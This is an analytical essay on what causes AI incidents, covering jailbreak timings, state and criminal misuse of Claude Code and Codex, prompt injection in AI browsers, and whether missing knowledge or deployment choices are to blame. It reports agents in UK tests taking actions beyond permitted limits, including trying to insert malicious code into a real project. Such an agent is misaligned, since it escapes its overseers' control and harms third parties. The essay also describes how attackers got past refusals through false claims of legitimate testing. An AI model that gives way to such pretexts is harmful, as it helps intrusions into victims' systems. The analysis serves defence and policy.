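| Two systems released six months apart, on biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Recent models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| One model, on different kinds of harmful request | About 10 minutes (outside biology) | About 5 hours (biological misuse) |

These times are for specialists, and the institute expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack. But the times measure how long it takes to develop a jailbreak, and others can copy a published one until the developer blocks it. The 10-minute result in the first row came from a weakness that was already public.

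Defences against hacking requests seem to have improved since then. In 2026 the institute needed about six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also gives the six-hour figure. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. Six hours is close to the best earlier results for biology, although the tests differed.

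If the same model takes five hours to break on one subject and 10 minutes on another, its developer evidently knew how to build stronger safeguards than it used on the second. This suggests the difference is partly a choice about where to spend money and computation, but some subjects are also easier to defend. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a pathogen more dangerous, while programmers ask about security flaws every day.

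Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 also came with classifiers meant to block hacking. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) reported in June that somebody had already got past its safeguards. When Anthropic made Fable 5 available again, it published a list of what the classifiers are and aren't designed to block, along with a draft scale for ranking jailbreaks by severity. A scale is useful because the word "jailbreak" covers both a trick that produces one forbidden sentence and one that unlocks a model for a whole hacking campaign.

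A publicly reported jailbreak doesn't always lead to harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that the company found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos, a related but more restricted model. But Fable was available for less than three months of that period, and Anthropic could count only the misuse it noticed.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

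In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' networks. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group worked for the Chinese state and targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

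People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. In one intrusion, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude copied a company's database and sorted its contents by their value as intelligence.

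Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse this kind of work, but the attackers got past that training by lying about who they were and why they were asking. Anthropic's account monitoring eventually detected the campaign because it went on for so long. The company then spent ten days establishing its extent, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying victims. Monitoring stopped the campaign, but only after the group had broken into some organisations.

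Claude's hallucinations hindered the attackers. Its output listed credentials it had supposedly obtained that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check all its results. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but the obstacle will presumably shrink as models hallucinate less.

Nearly all of this information comes from Anthropic, which benefits from looking vigilant and from its models looking powerful. But it also had to admit that its product had helped a foreign state break into government agencies, which makes the central claim more believable.

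### Mexican government records

A hacker used Claude and ChatGPT to attack Mexican public bodies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government Records* (2026) reports that the security company Gambit found the hacker had broken into at least nine organisations and stolen 195 million citizen records. The victims included the federal tax authority and, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Mexico City's civil registry and Monterrey's water utility.

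The evidence that a hacker bypassed Claude's safeguards is unusually good because the investigators and Anthropic, Claude's developer, agree on it. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that Claude first warned the user about malicious intent but eventually complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks. An Anthropic representative confirmed that the hacker had kept probing Claude until a jailbreak worked.

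Claude had therefore detected the danger at least once. A developer can suspend or review an account after repeated warnings of this kind, even if it doesn't know how to make the model refuse every time. Suspensions would sometimes lock out honest security testers, and attackers could open new accounts, but further attempts would become slower and riskier. Anthropic said that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, included probes that could disrupt misuse.

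### Fourteen companies and a stolen copy of Claude

The most detailed evidence comes from more than 1,000 recorded sessions that an attacker had with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. He had installed his AI agents on someone else's server, and its owner found them and gave the files to OALABS, a group of security researchers. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* describes their findings.

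The attacker had broken into at least 14 companies. He used a stolen copy of Claude Code that had belonged to a software developer. He often gave only vague orders, and Claude worked out which services were exposed, wrote the code to exploit them and collected the data. He also asked the same agent to edit his CV, which contained his full name and location.

Across all those sessions, Claude recorded nine policy violations and Codex recorded one. Most came after the attacker had stolen the data, when he asked how to make money from it. The agents often identified this request as unlikely in an honest security test. He eventually got a list of suggestions that included extortion, although the logs don't show that he made any money.

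He usually overcame the agents' reluctance by claiming that the work was legitimate, and thousands of honest security professionals tell them the same thing every day. The OALABS researchers therefore opposed making models refuse more requests, arguing that this would hurt defenders more than attackers, who could switch to older or less restrictive models.

Here the model lacked information as well as good judgement. A human expert given the same request couldn't have known whether the target's owner had agreed to the test. The developer could find out, for example by requiring customers to prove that they control a system before the agent attacks it. Checking only the customer's identity would have helped less, because the stolen copy of Claude belonged to an honest developer. Requiring proof of control would slow down legitimate testing, and the attacker might still evade the rule, because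 the developer would also need to recognise which commands amount to an attack.

### Safeguards that nobody had to bypass

Many other reports of AI misuse don't establish that a jailbreak took place. Anthropic's September 2026 account describes a French-speaking hacktivist who broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, mostly political parties, media organisations and the companies that serve them. He ran the campaign for a month on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use Claude. A stolen key hides the user's identity and makes someone else pay, but it doesn't change how the model responds to a harmful request. In most of the hacking cases, Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude refused anything first, so the cases show misuse but little about how well refusals work.

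In another of Anthropic's cases, a Russian-run propaganda operation in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator used claims from anonymous sources instead. The operation continued, but without the output that could most directly have led to someone's arrest or death.

In September 2026 Spain's data protection agency announced the country's first personal data breach by an AI agent, which had altered personal data and viewed invoices. *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes a security executive who inferred that the attacker had jailbroken an advanced model. The agency had said only that the agent used a known language model. If that model was open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its weights, it may have had no safeguards left to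 bypass.

In tests by the UK AI Security Institute in 2026, AI agents took 19 actions outside the permitted limits, including an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled their filters against hacking misuse. The institute attributes 17 of the actions to Claude Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. The actions resulted from the models' own behaviour and a test environment that let them reach real targets, not from a jailbreak.

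Around the start of 2026, Grok made sexualised images of real people, mostly without being jailbroken. Users of the social network X asked it to alter photographs of women so that they appeared in revealing clothing, and it often complied with a plain request. Some users may have had to work around a filter, but the practice spread because most didn't need to. xAI restricted the feature in January after a public outcry.

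The images seriously harmed real people, but blaming them on unsolved jailbreaks is misleading, because a company can refuse a plain request to undress a stranger without having an unbreakable safeguard. Other image generators routinely refused such requests, and xAI could have done the same before releasing the feature. Determined users would still have found ways around the rule, but far fewer people would have made such images if it had taken hours of work.

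### Could the attackers have done without the jailbreak?

A jailbreak causes only the harm that would not have happened without it. The attackers' main alternatives were ordinary hacking tools and an open-weight model.

The espionage group could have done much of its hacking without Claude. Anthropic found that it relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source programs for testing network security, and a state can hire skilled people to run them. Claude mainly saved labour, which probably let the group attack more organisations at once. Anthropic likewise says that the methods in its 2026 hacking cases were familiar but the work was faster and cheaper. A few of those attackers also used Claude to find previously unknown flaws, so familiar methods could still produce new means of attack.

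The man who broke into 14 companies depended on AI much more. He could have downloaded the same security tools, but he appears from the logs to have lacked the skill to use them well. The Mexican case is harder to judge because the attacker combined manual techniques with AI. Gambit found that the AI tools greatly shortened the time between getting into a system and controlling it.

An open-weight model would have been easier to misuse than Claude. The UK AI Security Institute found that people can cheaply undo such a model's refusal training and switch off any classifier that comes with it. Its developer can't fix a jailbreak in copies already downloaded. In December 2025 the institute estimated that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap held, open models comparable to the Claude of September 2025 were available without working safeguards by about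 May 2026.

Even so, criminals steal and resell access to Claude, and one group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. This suggests that attackers value the best closed models more than the open alternatives. But stolen access is free and requires no expensive hardware, so convenience may explain some of the demand.

If ordinary tools would have been enough for the attack, the incident is mostly an ordinary break-in, and a better safeguard would have reduced its speed or scale. If an open-weight model would have been enough, a perfect safeguard on Claude would not have changed the outcome, because the attacker would have used the open model instead. The deployment decision that mattered would then be the irreversible release of that model's weights.

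If the attacker needed a leading closed model, the failed safeguard contributed directly to the harm. This is most plausible when the attacker is unskilled and uses a new model before open models catch up. The institute argues that strong safeguards on the best models are therefore worthwhile even if they eventually fail, because they give defenders time to prepare.

Depending on the subject, a safeguard may fail because nobody knows how to build a better one or because the developer chose not to. For biological weapons, developers have increased the time needed to bypass safeguards from minutes to hours with little inconvenience to ordinary users, so a company that leaves out those defences has made a choice. For hacking, nobody has a reliable way to tell a legitimate security tester from a thief from their prompts alone. But a developer that offers an agent able to attack real networks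 still chooses how much proof of permission to require and how many warnings to allow before closing an account.

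## The argument that missing knowledge causes these incidents

Every leading developer has tried to stop its models from inventing facts, helping criminals and following instructions in strangers' emails, but none has fully succeeded. The obvious explanation is that nobody knows how. If this missing knowledge causes the incidents, more research would do the most to prevent further harm. Whether it counts as the cause depends partly on what "cause" means.

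### Three questions about cause

Someone who asks what caused an incident may want to know what would have prevented it, who is to blame, or which further effort would prevent the most incidents in future. Only the last question concerns a bottleneck, and the three can have different answers. In *Mata v. Avianca*, looking up *Varghese* would have kept the invented precedent out of court. Judge Castel blamed the lawyers, largely for how they behaved after Avianca's warning. The most useful further effort is probably to build the lookup into the software, because making two lawyers more careful does nothing for everyone else who files court documents.

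*Culpable Causation* (Alicke, 1992) describes a similar distinction drawn by the philosopher Joel Feinberg. He compared a cause to a lantern when it explains an event, to a stain when it marks a wrongdoer, and to a handle when it gives control over the outcome.

Most incidents could have been prevented in more than one way. Courts often ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" a particular factor, though Moore (2001) notes in *Causation in the law* that causing harm is not the same as being legally responsible for it. EchoLeak needed five things to go wrong, so each of the five passes the but-for test. Which one people call "the cause" depends on their purpose. In an example from the legal theorists Hart and Honoré, a woman blames her husband's indigestion on parsnips, while his doctor blames his stomach ulcer.

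Blame can also distort judgments about cause. Alicke asked 174 students about a driver, John, who was speeding home when he hit another car. Half read that he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present from his parents, and half that he wanted to hide cocaine. His motive had no bearing on the collision, but 69 of the 87 who read about cocaine named John as the primary cause, compared with 43 of the 87 who read about the present. We should therefore expect people to underrate missing knowledge as a cause of any incident where somebody behaved badly, as Castel found that the lawyers in *Mata* did.

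### A formula for the harm

A simple formula helps to compare ways of preventing future harm:

expected harm = uses × failure rate × share not caught × loss per uncaught failure

Suppose people ask a legal research tool 1,000,000 questions a year. It gets 1% of them wrong, users fail to catch 20% of the errors, and each uncaught error costs $500. The expected harm is then

1,000,000 × 1% × 20% × $500 = $1,000,000.

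Halving any of the four factors would halve the harm, so we can't identify a cause from the arithmetic alone. The bottleneck is the factor we can reduce with the least combined effort and loss of usefulness.

| Factor | One way to reduce it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | Stop answering some kinds of question | The benefit of those answers |
| Failure rate | Train a better model, or make it decline more often | Research that may fail, or fewer answers |
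| Share not caught | Look up every citation automatically | Building and running the software |
| Loss per uncaught failure | Admit and correct errors promptly | Some embarrassment |

This is a problem for the argument that missing knowledge causes these incidents. If nobody knows how to lower the failure rate, lowering it is the hardest option today, and a company with a deadline should work on something else. The argument makes more sense for the field as a whole over several years. Research may not find a method, but if it does, every developer can copy it, whereas a citation lookup protects only the products that include it. Missing knowledge could therefore be the bottleneck for the field even if each company that had an incident could have prevented it more easily in another way.

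The formula works best for hallucination and badly for attacks, because attackers choose their victims. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same office assistant, and a data theft would cost 990 of them $1,000 each and the other ten $10 million each. The average loss is about $101,000, but thieves will target the ten, so a typical theft will cost about 100 times that. If 500 companies stopped using the assistant but the ten valuable targets kept it, uses would halve, but the harm might not fall at all. Halving the failure rate might not help much either, because an attacker could send twice as many emails.

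The formula also treats the four factors as independent, but a lower failure rate may lead people to use a model more and check it less.

### The argument and its advocates

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The harm came through the failure.
2. Nobody knew a reliable fix for the failure at the time.
3. With such a fix, the harm would not have occurred.
4. Missing knowledge was therefore the bottleneck.

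The best evidence that missing knowledge causes these incidents is that competing companies have the same problem. Attackers in Gray Swan's arena have broken every agent they tried, even though any developer with an immune agent would have a great deal to gain by selling it. If only one company's agent obeyed planted instructions, we would suspect that company of carelessness.

New methods have also made some safeguards much cheaper, including Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers. Companies are more likely to use a cheap safeguard widely, so research can affect deployment decisions too.

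Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Barath Raghavan, a computer scientist, make this argument about prompt injection. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), an article on Schneier on Security, they wrote that "prompt injection resistance requires fundamental advances in AI science". They compared a model with a worker at a drive-through restaurant whose customer orders a burger and then demands the contents of the cash drawer. The worker knows what customers are entitled to ask for and can pause when something seems wrong. Schneier and Raghavan added that models are trained for the average case, while security depends on extreme cases.

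Schneier and Raghavan blame only some failures on missing science. They attribute models' overconfidence to training choices, and they say models lack a reflex to stop and reconsider because of poor engineering. They count jailbreaks as prompt injection, so their argument about missing science covers both kinds of attack. It doesn't cover hallucination, at least where overconfidence is the cause. That fits the finding that developers can avoid most wrong answers to short factual questions by letting the model decline to answer.

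Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar argument about jailbreaks in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025. He wrote that developers can discover a jailbreak only by trying it, because they don't understand how their models work inside. If they could look inside, he argued, they might be able to "systematically block all jailbreaks". He said he would bet strongly that within five to ten years researchers could reliably diagnose problems even in very advanced models.

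Even a complete understanding of a model would not always be enough to prevent these incidents, because developers cannot learn from the model's internals whether a user who asks for a security test has the target's permission.

Other researchers think the basic science has barely begun. A paper from 2026 traces prompt injection to confusion about roles, the labels meant to separate a user's words from other text, such as a web page. An attacker succeeds by writing text that imitates a more trusted role. The researchers write that roles "deserve a lot more study than they've gotten", in a passage reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection* (2026). An *MIT Technology Review* report carried by Slashdot includes the complaint that "There's been no study of the fundamental science here." If so few people have studied the problem, some useful discoveries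 may take fairly little work.

### Did the harm come through the failure?

Several well-known cases don't meet this condition. Air Canada's chatbot probably followed a script, and most users who got Grok to undress people in photographs did not need a jailbreak. Most of the harmful agent incidents in Wang and colleagues' catalogue involved no attacker, so even a perfect defence against prompt injection and jailbreaks would not have prevented them.

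Other cases clearly do, including *Mata*, the theft from Grok's wallet and the attack on Mexican government networks.

### Was there really no fix?

Nobody knew how to make a model immune to any of the three failures, but preventing a particular incident didn't require immunity. Looking up the citations would have been enough in *Mata*, and a spending limit would have prevented most of the loss from Grok's wallet. Restricted designs such as CaMeL can stop an email from adding steps to an agent's task. The premise is therefore true if "fix" means making the model immune, but often false if it means anything that would have prevented the harm. The opposing argument, that the decision to deploy causes these incidents, relies on those other measures.

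A defender of the knowledge argument can reply that such measures also depend on knowledge, because someone has to foresee each way harm could occur. Microsoft kept closing routes for getting data out of Copilot, and researchers kept finding new ones. A model that ignored planted instructions would have made all these routes much less dangerous. This reply is good for assistants with access to many kinds of data and tools, but not for invented precedents, because one kind of lookup catches nearly all of them.

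Sometimes only the user lacked the knowledge. Schwartz did not know that ChatGPT could make up cases, but researchers did, so more research would not have helped him. Such users have probably become less common. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans, 70% of whom said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. About three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they checked its output at least some of the time. But people tend to overstate their good habits in surveys, and even someone who checks one answer in ten could truthfully say they check some of the time.

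### Missing knowledge or a permanent limit

Some advocates of the knowledge argument also make claims that undermine it. The researchers in the *MIT Technology Review* report argue that no amount of training will fully solve the problem of roles. Schneier and Raghavan describe prompt injection as "an unsolvable problem", but soon afterwards they call for scientific advances and say nobody knows whether a model could be immune to it.

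If a fix exists and nobody has found it, research could be the bottleneck. A proof that no fix can exist would show a permanent limit, and it would then make no sense to blame incidents on the failure to find one. Research might still make the failure rarer, but companies would have to manage the remaining risk by limiting uses, catching more failures or reducing the loss from each.

Neither the theorems about hallucination nor the NCSC's argument about prompt injection establishes a minimum failure rate for the products people use. Failure rates have fallen a great deal since 2023, so there was clearly still something to discover then.

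The missing knowledge includes whether a complete fix is possible, and finding out would be valuable even if the answer were no. A company waiting for a model immune to attack before giving an assistant access to customers' files could then stop waiting and design a more restricted product.

### Would a fix have prevented the harm?

A fix prevents harm only if people use it, and many websites went unprotected against SQL injection for years. A fix for language models could spread faster because a few developers supply the models behind many products. These developers can often install the fix on their own servers, as Microsoft did after EchoLeak.

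Jailbreaks are harder, because the attacker chooses the model and could switch to an open-weight one that lacks the fix.

Progress is also more likely to be gradual than complete. A model that fails less often will usually do less harm, but if people come to trust it more, harm may fall less than the failure rate.

### How people respond to better models

Checking less can be a sensible response to a better AI model. *Counting the Bandages*, by the independent researcher Lijo (2026), shows why with a mathematical model of a worker who checks AI drafts. In Lijo's example, the worker takes five minutes on average to find an error if there is one. Repairing it takes ten minutes, while an error that gets through takes up 600 minutes later, so finding an error saves 590 minutes.

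The worker should keep checking as long as another minute is expected to save more than a minute. If an error is still there, a minute of checking has roughly a one-in-five chance of finding it. Checking is therefore worthwhile until the chance that the draft still contains an error falls to

5 ÷ 590 ≈ 0.85%.

This stopping point doesn't depend on how good the AI is. A better AI simply lets the worker reach it sooner, after

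5 × ln(failure rate ÷ 0.85%) minutes.

If the failure rate is already below 0.85%, the worker shouldn't check at all. Applied to several failure rates, Lijo's formulas give these results.

| AI's failure rate | Minutes of checking per draft | Share of errors not caught | Uncaught errors per 10,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 | 8% | 85 |
| 2% | 4.3 | 42% | 85 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 85% | 85 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 100% | 50 |

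Cutting the failure rate from 10% to 1% saves the worker more than 11 minutes per draft but doesn't reduce the number of errors that get through. Faster checking does reduce that number. If the worker could find an error in one minute on average instead of five, the stopping point would fall to 0.17%, and only about 17 errors would get through per 10,000 drafts at any of these failure rates. For work that people check carefully, a good lookup tool may therefore prevent more harm than a better model.

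The result assumes that workers know the failure rate and respond to it sensibly. Lijo tested parts of the theory on AI reviewers, not people. They let no wrong figures through when told the drafting model's true failure rate, but let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs when told the rate was a tenth of that.

The best-known experiment on people is Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. Some received recommendations from an AI that was about 85% accurate, and others from one that was about 75% accurate. Recruiters with the more accurate AI spent less time on each application, followed its advice more often and made somewhat worse decisions.

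However, the difference in decisions was small. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the paper's results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. A clearer difference appeared only on a measure that also counted the recruiters' confidence. Collins doubts that difference would replicate, partly because the two groups also read differently worded descriptions of their AI.

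His figures also suggest that the recruiters were still paying some attention. If they had copied the better AI every time, they would have been right about 85% of the time. They were right only 74.4% of the time, so they must have overruled it on at least a tenth of the applications, usually wrongly. The experiment is reasonable evidence that people put in less effort when an AI is more accurate, but poor evidence that better AI leads to worse decisions. It also shows that trusting a model too little can cause mistakes, a problem that *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes as understudied.

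Experiments by Shaw and Nave provide stronger evidence that people accept wrong answers. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that participants could choose whether to consult a chatbot. In the first experiment, those who consulted it followed more than 90% of its correct advice and about 80% of its wrong advice. Participants answered correctly about 46% of the time without the chatbot, 71% when it was correct and 31% when it was wrong. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave found that people with more trust in AI were more likely to follow its advice.

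On these figures, people would still benefit from a more accurate chatbot. If their behaviour stayed the same, access to one that was right 90% of the time would raise their accuracy from 46% to 67% (0.9 × 71% + 0.1 × 31%). But if users of the legal research tool missed 80% of its errors instead of 20%, the expected harm in the earlier example would rise from $1 million to $4 million.

The way a product presents its answers also affects how many errors people catch. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who saw an AI's explanation of an answer trusted it more and were worse at detecting its errors than people who had only the source document. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that one form of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI got right but did not significantly raise it on questions the AI got wrong.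 This difference did not appear when people instead answered parts of a question without seeing the AI's answer.

How much of a model's improvement could these reactions cancel? Suppose the legal tool's failure rate falls tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%. If people then use it twice as much and miss 60% of its errors instead of 20%, the expected harm is

2,000,000 × 0.1% × 60% × $500 = $600,000.

The harm falls by 40% instead of 90%. Even if people stopped checking completely, it would still fall unless use at least doubled or people gave the tool more important work. The fall in court cases about invented citations during 2026 suggests that better tools can still reduce harm overall.

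Greater trust in agents can also raise the loss from each failure. An Anthropic study, described in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, found that new users of Claude Code let it run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often (about 9% of the time, up from 5%), so they seem to have changed how they supervised it rather than stopped supervising it. But an agent that runs without asking can do more damage before anyone steps in. If companies responded to GPT-6 Astra's 18-fold improvement in OpenAI's injection test by giving it access to data worth 18 times as much, the expected loss from each injection attempt would not change.

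## The argument that the decision to deploy causes these incidents

A company that gives an agent access to valuable data is making a choice, however little anyone knows about stopping prompt injection. The main rival to the knowledge argument blames choices like this one. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The developer or deployer knew that the system could fail in this way.
2. It had a less exposed option, such as narrower permissions, more abstention, human confirmation, a delay or no release.
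3. That option would have prevented the harm at an acceptable cost.
4. The company did not take it.
5. The decision to deploy therefore caused the incident.

On this view, the lack of a fix does not excuse the company. A company that knows nobody can repair a fault should expect the failure and limit the damage in advance, whereas one that thinks it has repaired the fault may be honestly surprised when it returns.

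The argument depends heavily on the words "acceptable cost". Not releasing a product always prevents the harm it would have done, so without some limit on cost, the argument would blame carmakers for every crash. Suppose that an AI agent saves each user $50 a year more if it can enter their accounts than if it stays logged out, and that a successful theft costs the victim $10,000. (Both figures are invented.) Access to accounts is then worth the risk, on average, if the share of users robbed each year is below

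$50 ÷ $10,000 = 0.5%.

A company can't know the real incident rate before launch. An average across users also leaves out people who never agreed to the risk, such as a friend whose emails are in a user's inbox.

### What the makers of AI browsers knew

AI browsers are a good test of the first two premises because their makers wrote about prompt injection around the time of release. The browsers' built-in agents can act even on sites where the user is logged in.

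Before launching its browser, Comet, the AI search company Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits to test it. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes four prompt injection techniques that could extract private information from a user's Gmail. Perplexity therefore took the danger seriously before launch, though it may have fixed these particular vulnerabilities by then.

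In July 2025, researchers at Brave reported another weakness in Perplexity's Comet browser. Perplexity patched it within days, but the patch was incomplete, according to Beebom's *Perplexity’s Comet AI Browser Can Be Hijacked Through Malicious Instructions*. Brave made the attack public in August in Chaikin and Sahib's post *Agentic Browser Security*. Brave makes a rival browser and was building its own browsing agent, so it had a commercial interest in Comet's faults. Perplexity said it had fixed the weakness, but two months later Brave found that planted instructions could also reach Comet through screenshots, PPC Land reports.

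OpenAI released Atlas on 21 October 2025, when indirect prompt injection had been public for more than two and a half years and the attack on Comet for about two months. OpenAI told users in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) that instructions hidden in a web page or email could lead the agent to steal data from sites they were logged into, and that its safeguards "will not stop every attack". The next day its security chief, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection an "unsolved security problem" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025, *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*). Perplexity's security team also described the problem as unsolved that day, months after Comet's release.

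OpenAI described the limit on launch day, so it clearly knew about it. The evidence about Perplexity is less direct, but the company paid for an attack on its own product, so it presumably expected that an attack might work.

Less exposed options also existed. OpenAI's earlier ChatGPT agent worked in an isolated browser on the company's servers, and Google had kept its browsing agent, Project Mariner, out of Chrome, as Beebom points out. OpenAI also built several restrictions into Atlas.

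| Restriction | Use in Atlas at launch | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Agent can't run code, download files or install extensions | Applied to everyone | Some tasks |
| Agent can't reach other programs or files on the computer | Applied to everyone | Some tasks |
| Agent pauses on sensitive sites unless the user is watching | Applied to everyone | Time to do something else |
| Agent works without the user's logins | Left to the user | Help with email and other private accounts |
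| Agent works in an isolated browser on OpenAI's servers | Not used | Easy access to accounts already open in the browser |

The rule about watching may not have worked reliably. When Willison tested it on GitHub and a banking site, Atlas continued after he switched to another program.

Logged-out mode mattered most, because it keeps the agent away from the private data an attacker wants. Stuckey recommended it for any task that didn't require the user's accounts. He thought logged-in mode was best for narrow tasks on very trusted sites and warned against requests such as "review my emails and take whatever actions are needed". OpenAI therefore knew which setting and requests were safer, but it let each user decide. It could have started by allowing logged-in work on only a short list of sites. It did limit the agent to a preview for paying customers, while the browser was free.

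Both companies added protections later. By December, Comet asked for confirmation before it sent an email, changed a calendar or placed an order, according to Evoke Security (2025). That month OpenAI retrained Atlas's agent after its own automated attacker found a new class of attacks. By March 2026, OpenAI's check on outgoing data covered the web addresses that Atlas opened.

In February 2026, OpenAI also made the agent more persistent at tedious jobs such as going through hundreds of emails, according to its *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes. This exposed the agent to more messages from strangers. OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August 2026 because it was merging its products, not as a safety measure, and it moved the browsing features into its ChatGPT desktop app (The Next Web, 2026).

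The browsers meet the first two premises, but the attacks on them described here were demonstrations with no known victims, so there is no incident that the decision to deploy could have caused. The theft from Grok's wallet fits the whole argument better. Prompt injection had been public for more than three years, Bankrbot's operators almost certainly knew about it, and the missing spending limit would have been only a small inconvenience to honest users.

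### Normalization of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a book about the loss of a space shuttle, the sociologist Diane Vaughan proposed an explanation for why companies accept more of a known danger over time.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets. The design did not allow for any damage to these seals. When engineers found damage after an early shuttle flight, they studied it, decided the seals still had a margin of safety, and approved further flights. Those shuttles returned, so later damage seemed less alarming. The evening before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather, but their managers overruled them.

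Vaughan concluded that the people involved had accepted slightly more damage each time, without knowingly gambling with the crew's lives. What they had already accepted became the new standard, a process she called the normalization of deviance. Luu (2015) argued in *Normalization of deviance* that it is also common in software companies.

Johann Rehberger applied the idea to AI in Embrace The Red's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. He defines the deviance as a growing reliance on the output of language models, especially in agents, although the models are unreliable. According to a summary on daily.dev, he argues that companies mistake a lack of successful attacks for good security, and that competition leads them to skip isolation, narrow permissions and human oversight. Willison shared the worry in a piece of the same title and asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection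 before it caused a loss that made headlines.

A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The space shuttle flew 24 times without a disaster before Challenger was destroyed on the 25th flight. If each flight had a 12% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights would be about 5% (0.88^24), so the earlier record could not rule out a risk that high. A year without thefts is even weaker evidence that AI agents are safe, because criminals may ignore agents until the agents have access to enough money.

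From the outside, normalization of deviance can look just like a reasonable acceptance of risk, because in both cases a company knows about a danger and goes ahead. A company that has weighed the risk can say before launch what rate of successful attacks it will accept, how much access the agent should have at that rate, and what result would make it withdraw the product. It then attacks its own product to measure the rate, and gives the agent more access only when the rate falls. A company that has normalized deviance gives the agent more access because nothing bad has happened yet, and raises its limits whenever it reaches them.

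Written procedures are not enough to prevent this. NASA held formal reviews before each launch and recorded its reasons for accepting the damaged seals. A better test is whether an organization keeps to a limit when it becomes inconvenient.

OpenAI's handling of Atlas is hard to classify. The company spent thousands of hours attacking its own agent, warned its users, and retrained the model when it found a new weakness, which suggests it was still paying attention to the risk. But in its launch post it didn't state a rate of successful attacks at which it would withdraw the agent, though it may have set one internally. Four months later it encouraged longer jobs involving email. That may have been justified, because the agent had become more resistant to attacks since launch, but outsiders can't judge this without knowing what limit OpenAI was using.

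### Objections

Every useful technology goes on sale with some failures left in it, and a company that waited for an agent nobody could fool might wait forever. This is a good reply to the claim that agents that can be fooled should not be on the market, but not to the question of why logged-out mode wasn't the default, because the company could still have sold the product with that setting.

A restriction on AI should be weighed against the benefits it would remove, rather than all the benefits of AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. He mentioned that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But medical research does not depend on whether a shopping agent can read its user's mail. The security researcher Charlie Eriksen doubted that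 AI browsers were yet worth the risk for everyday users, according to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*. Whether they are worth it remains a matter of judgement, because the rate of theft is unknown.

Hindsight is a more serious problem for the argument, because people who know that something went wrong tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Relying on documents from before the event helps, but a general warning predicts very little. OpenAI wrote that some attacks would get through, which is true of almost any software connected to the internet. If courts and journalists treated every such warning as proof that a company foresaw a particular theft, companies would publish fewer warnings and users would know less. A specific report, such as the one xAI received about the Grok leak, is much better evidence of foresight.

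Others share the responsibility. OpenAI told Atlas users to weigh the trade-offs when deciding what information to give the agent. University of Sydney's *OpenAI's Atlas browser promises ultimate convenience* (2025) accused the company of shifting the burden of safety onto unsuspecting consumers, and Willison thought the burden unfair for almost any user. Users could log out, but they could not see hidden text on a page or find out how often attacks on Atlas worked. It seems fairest to judge each party by the options it alone had. Only OpenAI could move the agent to an isolated browser, only Bankrbot could limit its own transfers, and only the user could decide not to log in.

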